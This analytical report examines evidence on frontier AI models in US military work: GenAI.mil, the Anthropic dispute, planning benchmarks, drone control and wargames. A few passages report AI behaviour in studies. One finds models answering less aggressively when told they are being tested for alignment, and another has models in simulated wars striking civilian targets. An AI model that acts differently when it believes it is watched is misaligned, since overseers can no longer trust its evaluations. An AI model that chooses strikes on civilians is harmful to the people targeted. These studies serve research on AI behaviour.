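The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini. Employees saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, cites reports that the launch was rushed and that some staff had not heard of the portal beforehand. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have since made GenAI.mil their preferred AI system for general use.

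ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, after almost nine months in which the portal had offered only Google's models. The Pentagon had planned to add ChatGPT in early July, as Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, but security testing took months.

The published user numbers are inconsistent. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported in June that 1.5 million people used the portal every day, up from 80,000 at its launch. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that only about 500,000 of the 1.7 million people who had tried the portal used generative AI nearly every day. He also dated the 80,000 figure to the start of President Trump's second term in January 2025, when staff relied on models built by the Air Force's research laboratory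 and other offices, so by his account the growth took about 20 months rather than six.

Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the total had already reached almost 1.7 million by early July. Either growth stopped over the summer or officials kept repeating an old number. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Either one of these figures was out of date or they measured different things.

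Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of value, because some people use the portal under orders. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The half-million near-daily users are better evidence, because people rarely open a useless tool every day, although managers' orders could explain some of that use too.

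### Typical tasks and limits

Most military use of these models is routine. A person familiar with OpenAI's military business told Fortune that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and that much of it is document-heavy work in personnel, logistics and contracting. Staff use the portal to write job descriptions and fill in travel forms. They also use it for reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). When the Pentagon added Grok, it promised that the model would help forces carry out "missions faster and with greater precision", but the examples it gave were supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff.

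A GenAI.mil task force is streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The corps tested Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but its involvement with the task force doesn't show that GenAI.mil helps it fight, since a combat headquarters also does administrative work such as processing leave requests and supply forms.

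The portal's main limit is that staff cannot use it for classified material, such as a secret war plan or an intercepted call. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Mazol said the Pentagon would deploy frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks as well.

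Computing power is another limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department lacks the capacity to put AI into everything. He wants to cut running costs by using models of the right size for each job. A travel form, for example, probably doesn't need a frontier model.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

An unnamed US official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of work there achieves as much as four hours on government computers.

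The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and it does not compare work with and without a frontier model. The official could use GenAI.mil at work, but said that it had no API (a connection that lets other software send requests to a model), did not work inside the official's inbox and did not let the official build agents. The home computer may also have had fewer security restrictions. Much of the difference could therefore come from the software around the model.

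Another official said earlier in 2026 that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, so the platform evidently supports some kind of agent. The official who uses Claude at home may have meant agents that can act in other programs, such as e-mail.

No controlled study appears to have measured how much time GenAI.mil saves. If each of its 500,000 near-daily users saved half an hour a day, the total would equal the work of about 31,000 full-time employees, or 1 percent of the Pentagon's workforce of 3 million. That would be a large administrative gain, but it would become a military advantage only if staff used the time in ways that made the forces fight better.

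### Intelligence, logistics and code

The Pentagon has also used frontier models for work closer to the war. Pentagon officials said that Claude turned long reports into summaries for analysts, organized logistics data and helped find gaps in supply chains, according to CBS News reporting relayed in TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. The officials gave no figures for time saved.

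Summaries are most useful to analysts who have far more reports than they can read. They help less if an analyst has to check each one against the original, and a summary that leaves out an important detail can do harm. In logistics, finding a shortage early gives planners more time to move or order supplies. But the US shortage of interceptors shows the limits of early warning, because factories still need time to build more missiles.

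There is even less public evidence on military coding. Without an API, programmers have to copy code in and out of a chat window, which is much slower than using a coding agent. Maven may be an exception, because Claude may have written some of its workflows. Such code would keep running after the Pentagon dropped Claude, but engineers would have had to connect any code that calls Claude to another model.

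### The classification pilot

In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for deciding how secret information is. The memo calls for a small deployment within six months, using a set of Air Force tools called ACME. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

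An Air Force notice described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, one person would need about 1,170 years of full-time work to read them all. Software could work faster, but if it got 1 percent of the pages wrong, it would misclassify 1.4 million.

Better classification could help in a war fought alongside allies, because over-classified information may reach them late or not at all. But Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that the software could release secrets by mistake. An adversary could also piece together a secret from several documents that each look harmless.

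The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use. ACME is narrow AI if it sorts documents with a model trained only for that job. The pilot is too new to have saved any time, so it is not yet evidence for either general-purpose or narrow AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026 came closer to testing the value of a frontier model than anything on GenAI.mil, because the military had to replace a model it was using in a war.

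Anthropic allowed broad national security use of Claude, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused.

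The Pentagon argued that a supplier interferes in military command if it limits the lawful uses of an important tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Anthropic's limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (Fortune, 2026).

On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government usually reserves this penalty for companies from adversarial countries, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The designation became formal on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

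The Pentagon used two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and permanently blocked one designation (CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quotes the news reports). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
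- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials of both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands in the meantime. Neither court was deciding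 how well Claude did its military work.

### Signs of dependence

Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic took effect immediately, but Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services for the Pentagon to another provider. The bombing of Iran began the day after the announcement, and US forces kept using Claude. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon would not phase the model out until it had found a replacement.

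Anthropic did not press for a sudden end to the military's use of Claude either. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". He had an interest in presenting his product as important, but the Pentagon's decision to keep using a model it had just called a security risk supports his claim.

The Pentagon had no ready alternative to Claude because it relied on no other frontier model in classified work. In September, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, called this reliance on a single model a mistake and said the military would have had the same problem if its only model had fallen behind its competitors. His admission is fairly credible because he was criticizing his own department, although the reliance began under the previous administration.

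This kind of dependence shows more about how hard the model is to replace than about how much it helps, since an army would also need months to replace its payroll software.

### How the replacement went

Some contractors began replacing Claude within days. Ten defense start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using it for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The military took longer, and in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

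On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven and the other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven changed models within about four and a half months of the ban.

The last 10 percent may have been the hardest. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* ("The Pentagon will say goodbye to Anthropic by the end of September") had already reported 90 percent on August 26, so the figure had not changed in two weeks. The 180 days, counted from the March order, ended on September 2, more than a week before Michael spoke. He did not explain whether he meant 90 percent of systems, users or tasks.

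Michael called the transition "great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Users' preferences are useful evidence, but he named no test and gave no numbers. Grok's speed is an advantage only if its answers are good enough to use. Users may also have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with a version of Claude that was several months old, which would have favored ChatGPT.

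Michael had a strong reason to say that the switch had gone well. He had negotiated with Anthropic himself, and Axios reported that he was on the phone offering the company a deal when Hegseth announced the designation. He spoke to reporters in September, two weeks before the appeals court ruled on the designation. Admitting that staff worked worse without Claude would have made the Pentagon's decision look harmful. His claim that Maven had moved is easier to believe than his claim that users were happier, because thousands of Maven users would know if the first was false.

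The replacements were probably also used for less demanding work than Claude was. The heaviest reported bombing of Iran ended in early April, and the Pentagon was still testing alternatives in June. Even if Maven ran smoothly on ChatGPT and Grok over the summer, that would not show how they would have performed on a day with 1,000 strikes.

### What a quick replacement implies

If Michael's account is broadly right, no single laboratory's model was decisive for the US military. Several companies make models that can summarize reports, draft plans and connect Maven's tools well enough for staff to carry on. The growth of GenAI.mil also suggests this. The dispute stopped the Pentagon from offering Claude there too, as it had planned, but the portal still gained more than a million users with Gemini.

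Replacing Claude doesn't show that the military could do without any frontier model. The Pentagon never tried that, because it kept Claude running until other frontier models were ready. The NGA official estimated that a language model added 4,000 targets a day in Maven. If that is right and all four companies' models work equally well, switching from one company's model to another's would not reduce the number of targets, but removing them all would reduce it by 4,000 a day.

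| Frontier models available in Maven | Targets a day lost without Claude | Targets a day lost without any frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok | 0 | 4,000 |

Claude's marginal contribution falls to zero once the Pentagon has connected equally good substitutes, but the contribution of frontier models as a group stays the same. The top row describes the Pentagon's position in February. If it had cut off Claude on the first day of the war, it would have lost the full benefit, whatever that was, until a replacement was working. The six-month transition avoided that loss but also removed the best chance to measure the benefit.

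The Pentagon chose other frontier models to replace Claude, rather than a smaller open-weight model or no model at all. Its officials evidently thought a frontier model was worth having. But Hegseth was also pushing the whole department to adopt AI, so they might have made the same choice without evidence that their staff needed a frontier model.

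## Tests of general-purpose models on military tasks

Because the Pentagon kept a frontier model in Maven throughout the Iran war, controlled tests show more clearly what such a model adds. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that general-purpose models are better at directing other software than at locating objects in pictures or steering a drone. The best-known planning tests are harder to interpret because the US Air Force has not said what kind of software it tested.

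### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the Air Force held three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that compared software with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and assign them targets. Six companies and an Air Force team took part in each of the last two experiments.

| Experiment | Task | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, spring 2025 | Responding to threats | Baseline | Seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
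| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Problems involving air, sea, space and cyber forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Up to 90% faster, 97% viable for the best tool |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain in plans produced per second in the DASH-2 experiment. The wait for a set of plans fell 120-fold, from 16 minutes to 8 seconds. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversees the experiments, reported a sixteen-fold gain in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two articles may be describing different tools or different parts of the task.

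Checking the plans would use up much of the time saved. If an officer spent one minute on each of the ten plans, the whole job would take about 10 minutes, compared with the staff's 16. The plans have to be checked because the mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes one, which was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Ohlund said the software's error rate was about the same as people's.

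DASH-3 is more informative because it measured quality as well as speed, but the comparison favored the software. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), most participants had trained for air operations but were given one hour for problems that also involved ships, satellites and jamming. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers deliberately put the participants under stress. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and "translated all the narratives" for its program.

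The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for the staff in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

The Air Force has not said which tools, if any, were language models. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account of DASH-3, mentions the risk that language models unfamiliar with military jargon will make things up, which suggests that some teams used them. Raft, a company that took part in a DASH event, said its platform included large language models. But its press release, which Defense and Munitions reprinted, describes a separate program as the "decision engine".

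Some details suggest conventional software. Two DASH-2 vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A program that lists and ranks combinations of aircraft and weapons can easily produce this kind of output. A single fix to an algorithm would have raised one vendor's share of valid solutions from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That also seems more typical of ordinary code than of a language model. A tool could combine the two, with a language model reading the briefing and an optimizer building the plan.

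The DASH results are therefore good evidence that software can speed up planning, but they can't be credited to frontier models. The 2025 figures may also be out of date. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's account of a later round, gives no new figures for speed or viability.

### A benchmark of mission analysis

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models that are definitely general-purpose on mission analysis, in which staff read all the documents about a crisis and define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. The models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded them. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge planning project.

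The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of sixteen models met 58 percent of the requirements whose answers were stated in a single document, 49 percent of those that involved combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that involved inference. The models were worst at anticipating what the commander would need to know before deciding, meeting 31 percent of those requirements.

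Most failures were omissions. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, a brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and called for publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. A tired officer could easily miss such a gap, because no sentence in the brief is wrong. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

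These scores can't show whether models are better or worse than staff, because no people wrote briefs for comparison. The word limit also lowered scores, and the four military planners who checked the grading often disagreed with each other. A planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, so a model's incomplete draft could still save days if the team can find what is missing without redoing the whole analysis.

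The benchmark offers a rare comparison of frontier and open-weight models. On a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, Muse Spark scored 0.574, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.505. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the test doesn't show that Claude is better than GLM-5.3. This weakens the case that an army needs a frontier laboratory to produce these briefs.

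The tests are from October 2026 and include GPT-6 Astra, so they are more recent than most evidence on language models in war. Scores will probably keep rising, since GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than the older GPT-5.4. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

### Finding objects in aerial and satellite images

General-purpose models have done badly at locating objects in images taken from above. *GeoSolver* (March 2026) reports that commercial models typically scored below 15 percent on the overlap between their box around an object and the correct one, measured as a share of the area the two boxes cover together. Two boxes of equal size score 15 percent when only about a quarter of each lies inside the other, which is far too imprecise for aiming a weapon.

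One reason is that these models learned mostly from ground-level pictures. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) points out that a car's wheels are not visible from directly overhead. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) judged Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a small open model too unreliable to detect vehicles in aerial images without further training.

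These results may be out of date. Flash Lite is a small, cheap model, and the *GeoSolver* study included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old when the study appeared. benvanroo's estimate that Claude comes close to dedicated detectors is compatible with these low scores, because it is about whether an image contains a military object, not where the object is.

Training on the right images seems to matter more than the type of model. On one set of images, *GeoSolver*, itself a vision-language model trained on satellite images, drew a box that overlapped the correct one by at least 75 percent in 68 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for a general-purpose open model. *DroneFINE* (2026) adapted a vision-language detector to drone pictures and beat the previous best result on a standard test by 2.3 percentage points. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR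 Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports 98 percent accuracy at identifying details of military vehicles in radar images after similar training, though the benchmark was still unfinished.

Dedicated detectors also perform poorly without suitable training. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors trained only on civilian images. The test used 3,316 unpublished video frames of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles in France and Norway. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, yet the best scored just under 30 percent on average precision, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. The team concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

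None of these tests compared a current frontier model with a detector trained on military images, using the same military pictures for both. That comparison would be the most useful to an army choosing between them.

Combining general-purpose models with narrow AI can help. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) tested how well ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA counted aircraft in images, with and without a detector's boxes drawn on them. The boxes improved the counts by 48 percent on average. The study does not give the detector's own counts, so it is unclear whether the language models counted any better than the detector alone, although they could also answer other questions about the images.

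### Language models as drone pilots

Few projects have let language models fly drones directly. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) found that 5 percent of research projects and 11 percent of developers' projects did so. The best recent test is *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), by Park, Lee and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud. They gave ten models a drone's camera view and an instruction such as "go to the white car". At each step the model could fly toward a point, turn, stop to think or declare that it had arrived.

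The team also trained a small model with 2 billion parameters on drone actions. The table compares it with two frontier models. The last column is for a test in which each model wrote orders for four other models, each flying one simulated drone.

| Model | Seconds per decision | Success in simulation | Success in real flight | Real flight, moving targets | Success as commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
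| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 64% | 45% | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 46% | 30% | 20% | 87% |
| Small trained model | 0.6 | 31% | 55% | 50% | 3% |

The frontier models recognized their targets but reacted too slowly to follow moving ones. In the outdoor simulations, the moving targets traveled at 0.3 meters a second, less than a fiftieth of the speed of a truck at 60 kilometers an hour. The small model's overall lead in real flight is weak evidence, because each model flew only 20 times and the small model had only two more successes than Gemini. Its lead on moving targets is clearer: it succeeded in five of ten flights, compared with two for Claude and none for Gemini.

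The ranking reversed when the models acted as commanders. In the hardest task, the drones had to read numbers on three signs, and the commander had to add them up and send a drone to the sign showing the total. Gemini and Claude succeeded in 80 percent of simulated attempts. No other commander, including the small model trained to fly, succeeded in more than 40 percent.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, gave language models a more limited role. The model sends commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point", a separate program blocks forbidden commands, and ordinary autopilot software carries out the rest. Eight of eleven models completed at least 90 percent of six short flying missions in simulation.

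Language models did worse on longer missions. A conventional script completed a 37.8-minute flight, but when models supervised the same mission, six of nine trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute some of the failures in their study to their own software, which gave the models misleading reports of progress. Better software should prevent those failures, even with the same models.

Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* proposes putting a language model on board a drone to direct narrow modules for vision, flight and navigation. The model could carry out a whole attack without a pilot. The essay argues that this would favor the United States and China because they have the most sensors and intelligence to supply such a model with information.

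The essay reports no trials. The NAVER results support dividing the work between a commander and pilots. But the pilots in that test were also general-purpose models, and the best commanders were too large to fit on a drone. Ramos Silva and Burke's system is closer to the proposal because it pairs a language model with a conventional autopilot, though in most of their flights the model did not run on the aircraft.

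### Delay and power

*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) found that sending a single small picture over a field radio took about 8 seconds, and that models in data centers took another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer. An attack drone can cover the last few hundred meters to its target in that time, and a better model in the data center would not make the radio link faster.

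The delay can be large even with a good connection. In real flights for *SatNav* (2026), passing video from the controller to a nearby computer took 3 to 5 seconds, while the model took a quarter of a second. Engineers could shorten that delay with a better video link, but not with a smarter model.

Running the model on the drone avoids the link but limits the model's size. The team that timed the field radio ran a language model with only half a billion parameters on a computer that weighs about 180 grams and draws up to 25 watts. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested larger models in simulation, on a graphics processor of the kind a drone or vehicle might carry. A model with 11 billion parameters took more than 31 seconds per question, and one with 1.8 billion completed 80 percent of its missions.

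This limit will probably ease as small models keep improving and chips do more work per watt. But a detector will also benefit from better chips, and it already needs far less computing power.

### Judgment in simulated wars

Two wargame studies from 2024 increased concern about letting language models make military decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had models play eight nations in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts. The models in these studies escalated conflicts, differed from one another and gave inconsistent answers. They are now several generations old, so the studies are mainly of historical interest.

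*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's method to measure legal and moral risk. In each simulation, one model played all six nations in an air war for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets such as power stations. Drinkall tested three models and ran the simulation 30 times with each.

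All three models sometimes attacked purely civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 did so in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Llama chose 3.5 such strikes per run on average, and Gemini 0.9. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from an average of 16.5 early in a run to 27.7 late in it.

Llama's civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of the 252 actions in a run, if every nation used all its actions. That rate would still be unacceptable in a real war. But the menu offered strikes on hospitals and refugee camps, which a military system could leave out. Drinkall also did not have people play the same game, and says the results do not predict how versions adapted for the military would behave. The three models are out of date too, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The large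 difference between models is more likely to last, and is a good reason to test each model before using it.

A different problem with tests of newer models is that the models may behave better because they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models that he was testing their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3.

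All 20 models became less willing. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of them without the sentence and for only eight with it. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. His scenarios were only a few lines long, so a score of 20.7 does not show how a model would advise a real government. But a model that passes an obvious safety test may still give more aggressive advice at a headquarters, and making it more capable does not by itself solve this problem.

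### Language models trained for war

Some companies argue that general-purpose models are poorly suited to war and that armed forces need models trained for it. Scale AI, for example, adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a model for military planning and intelligence work. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system, MilChat. Its developers trained the Chinese open-weight model Qwen-7B further on military data so that personnel could look up enemy equipment offline.

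One argument for such models is that commercial ones refuse some military work. MA-Bench provides good evidence of this. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of the model's 50 briefs, including all those on one of the ten crises. Without those nine, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 5. The filter was therefore the problem, and the developer could relax it for military customers without training a new model. The Pentagon sought something similar when it requested OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates".

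Another argument is that general-purpose models lack military knowledge. They were trained on published doctrine but not on secret plans and reports, and a stronger model trained on the same public text would have the same gap. Additional training could fill it, but staff can also include the relevant documents with each question. COA-GPT, an experimental planning system, works this way and proposes courses of action within seconds. Which method works better probably depends on the task. Including a unit's supply report with a question is enough for a model to use it, but recognizing vehicles in unfamiliar radar images requires extra training.

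Scale AI sells military models, so it has an interest in this argument. Its benchmark, MA-Bench, does not settle the question because the 20 models tested do not include Defense Llama or any other model trained for war. Running Defense Llama, the original Llama 3 and a current frontier model on the same ten crises would show how much the military training adds and whether a newer general-purpose model already outperforms Defense Llama.

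## Arguments for narrow AI, frontier models and organization as the source of advantage

People attribute the gains that armies have made with AI to narrow models, to frontier models, or to an army's ability to put any new technology to use. Few people accept only one of these explanations, and each can be correct for only some of the gains.

### The argument for narrow AI

Grossman and Goldman come close to this argument when they write that a working model in the field always beats a better one in the laboratory. Steckler shares its factual basis, since he finds that the US military's AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data. The argument has three premises:

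1. The largest measured gains came from models that detect objects or score people.
2. States without a frontier laboratory obtained those gains.
3. Conditions at the front favor small models.

The public record supports the claim that narrow AI has produced measured gains, with examples including guided drones in Ukraine, target recommendation in Gaza and computer vision in Maven. Secrecy may hide comparable gains from language models, but undisclosed gains can't be counted as evidence for them. The one official who gave separate figures from inside Maven credited computer vision with the larger proportional increase in targets, but language models with more additional targets.

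A more serious problem is that narrow AI had little competition when most of these results came in. The strikes in Gaza that drew attention to Lavender date from 2023, the research on the Scarlet Dragon exercises ended in February 2024, and CSIS published its Ukrainian hit rates in March 2025. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best models of March 2025 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, but only half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours by the same measure. Defenders of narrow AI can reply that US forces used a frontier model in Iran and nobody has traced better hits or a better campaign to it, but nobody has traced such gains to computer vision there either.

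Ukraine, Russia and Israel all fielded narrow AI without a frontier laboratory of their own. Russia did so even though sanctions restrict its access to chips. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites an open-source count of about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024 with the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of them hit. If the count relies on published videos, it leaves out many misses. There is also no hit rate for Lancets without machine vision to compare with Russia's figure.

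These armies relied on foreign technology. The Lancet carries smuggled Nvidia computers, and Ukrainian developers start from free vision models that others built. But chips and open software are not the same as access to a frontier model. The cases show that armies could make these gains without such access, though a frontier model might still have helped.

The claim about conditions at the front is strong for drones, where jamming, weight and delay all count against large models, but weak for headquarters, which can reach a data center. Narrow models may also have little room left to improve. Steckler cites studies suggesting that the kind of detector traditionally used on drones is no longer improving much on leading benchmarks. Telling a working tank from a wreck, or a fighter from a civilian, may require a larger model that can reason about the scene.

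Manufacturers deserve some of the credit for guided drones. Grossman and Goldman note that more expensive weapons have been able to lock onto a patch of an image since the 1970s. The change in Ukraine was largely in price, which fell far enough for an army to use the technique on a $500 drone.

### The argument for frontier models

Researchers at CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University, apply this argument to the United States. According to The Decoder, they want the Pentagon to build closer relationships with frontier laboratories and bring in field engineers and data scientists as well as software. The government's break with Anthropic worries them for that reason.

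One argument for frontier models is that they could speed up the work that follows detection. When cameras and detectors produce more reports than a staff can read, gathering and interpreting them becomes the slow step, and much of that work involves language. Cukor estimated that Maven's analysts once spent almost all their time gathering data, which suggests how much time could be saved.

But an army can speed up information gathering without a language model. In 2007 the National Security Agency (NSA) deployed Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq to counter roadside bombs. The system combined intercepted signals with satellite images, information from raids and reports from the ground. Grossman and Goldman write that because the data was processed in Iraq, troops received it in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks. Goldman works for the NSA, so their account isn't neutral, but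 a large gain is plausible. Language models can help more with interpretation, which is harder to program in advance.

Other delays, such as waiting for permission to fire, limit the gain from faster interpretation. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If a language model cut the time a staff needs to prepare an attack from 60 minutes to 12, the total with a 5-minute wait would fall from 65 minutes to 17, which is almost four times as fast. With an hour's wait, it would fall from 120 minutes to 72, which is less than twice as fast. Shortages of missiles and crews also limit the gain.

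Supporters can answer that these limits make good choices more valuable. A force with ten missiles gains much more from knowing which ten targets matter most than from having a list of a thousand. This is their best reply, but no measurements support it yet.

The Pentagon kept Claude running during a war and replaced it only with other frontier models. It acts as if it needs them, but demand can reflect fashion rather than need. Grossman and Goldman criticize the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy for concentrating on the newest models without a plan for deciding which uses would bring the most value. The US military has misjudged technology before. According to Steckler, the general who ran the Army's aviation center dismissed calls for more drones in 2016, saying that the Army already had thousands. A war later proved the value of drones, and the military could now be making the opposite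 mistake by overvaluing chatbots.

Rapid progress is the best reason to expect more from frontier models than their record shows. METR finds that the length of the tasks these models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if an army's models are seven months behind its rival's, they can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

However, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. Grossman and Goldman explain that language models became good at writing code partly because so much code is available online and because answers are fairly easy to check. Good data on war is much scarcer, and a staff may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Some of the progress carries over, since newer models also scored higher on the mission-analysis benchmark MA-Bench, though even the best left many gaps.

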